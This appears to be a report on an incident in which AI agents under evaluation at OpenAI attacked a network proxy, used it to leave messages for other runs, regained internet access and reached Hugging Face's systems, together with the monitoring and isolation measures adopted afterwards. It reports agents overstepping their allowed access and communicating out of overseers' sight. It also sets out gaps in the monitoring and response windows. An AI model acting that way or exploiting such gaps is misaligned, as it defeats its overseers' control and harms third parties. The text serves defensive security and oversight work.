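OpenAI's later changes assume that an attacker or an agent may take over any single service, so they don't depend on finding every fault in the proxy. The company now requires high-risk work to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and a separate set around the wider group of machines. Neither the agent's workload nor a compromised service should be able to change those controls. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

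OpenAI no longer allows high-risk workloads to reach the internet, even indirectly. If a task needs web content, they can get it only from a service that supplies stored copies. For other research workloads, OpenAI considers requests to fetch live pages case by case. This is close to Codex's default for web search, but with a stronger boundary.

Agents that were supposed to work separately had also been leaving messages for one another in the proxy, so an agent's behaviour depended partly on what other agents had written there days earlier. In a hermetic environment, one run's notes can't become another run's input unless someone declares them. Rebuilding the proxy deleted the messages, but agents soon started leaving new ones.

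Removing the shared password makes it easier to see which run did what, and limiting permitted requests gives agents fewer places to write. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, which should help when a message gets through. For `billing`, the natural precautions would be separate credentials for each session, read-only packages, and no writable storage that outlasts the session. Someone would also have to test the proxy for less obvious places where an agent could leave text.

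**Monitoring.** OpenAI was not running its trajectory monitors on these evaluations. The company's security software raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Another team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, 12 days after the agents had regained internet access.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the chain of thought in all training and evaluation that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more capable Astra-class models, the rule covers every use in which the model has tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also adding sensors on the host machines, setting tripwires, and building tools that can stop a whole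 class of evaluations at once.

Even under these rules, an agent could keep working for up to an hour after OpenAI detects a problem. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and they then have another 30 minutes to investigate before anyone pauses the work. The network controls have to hold during that time.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, since some agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But investigators had used what they knew about the incident to make the monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

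The new controls have slowed research at OpenAI, as the company accepted they would in its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026). It later paused some of its training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. A company using an agent to fix invoices needs far less protection, but it would still have to choose between security and speed, on a smaller scale, whenever it considered closing an opening that its developers relied on.

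Some of the trouble began with tasks the agents could not complete. In May, one agent received a spreadsheet task that linked to online files, but its environment had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying and eventually attacked the proxy, one of the few services it could reach. Later, 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

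OpenAI is now training models to ask for help or stop when a task is broken, and rewarding them for recognising that it is. Whoever closes the network can also prevent some of these cases by first checking that the task doesn't depend on anything outside it. If the `billing` bug report links to a customer's invoice on a website, someone should put a copy of the invoice in the container before the agent starts.
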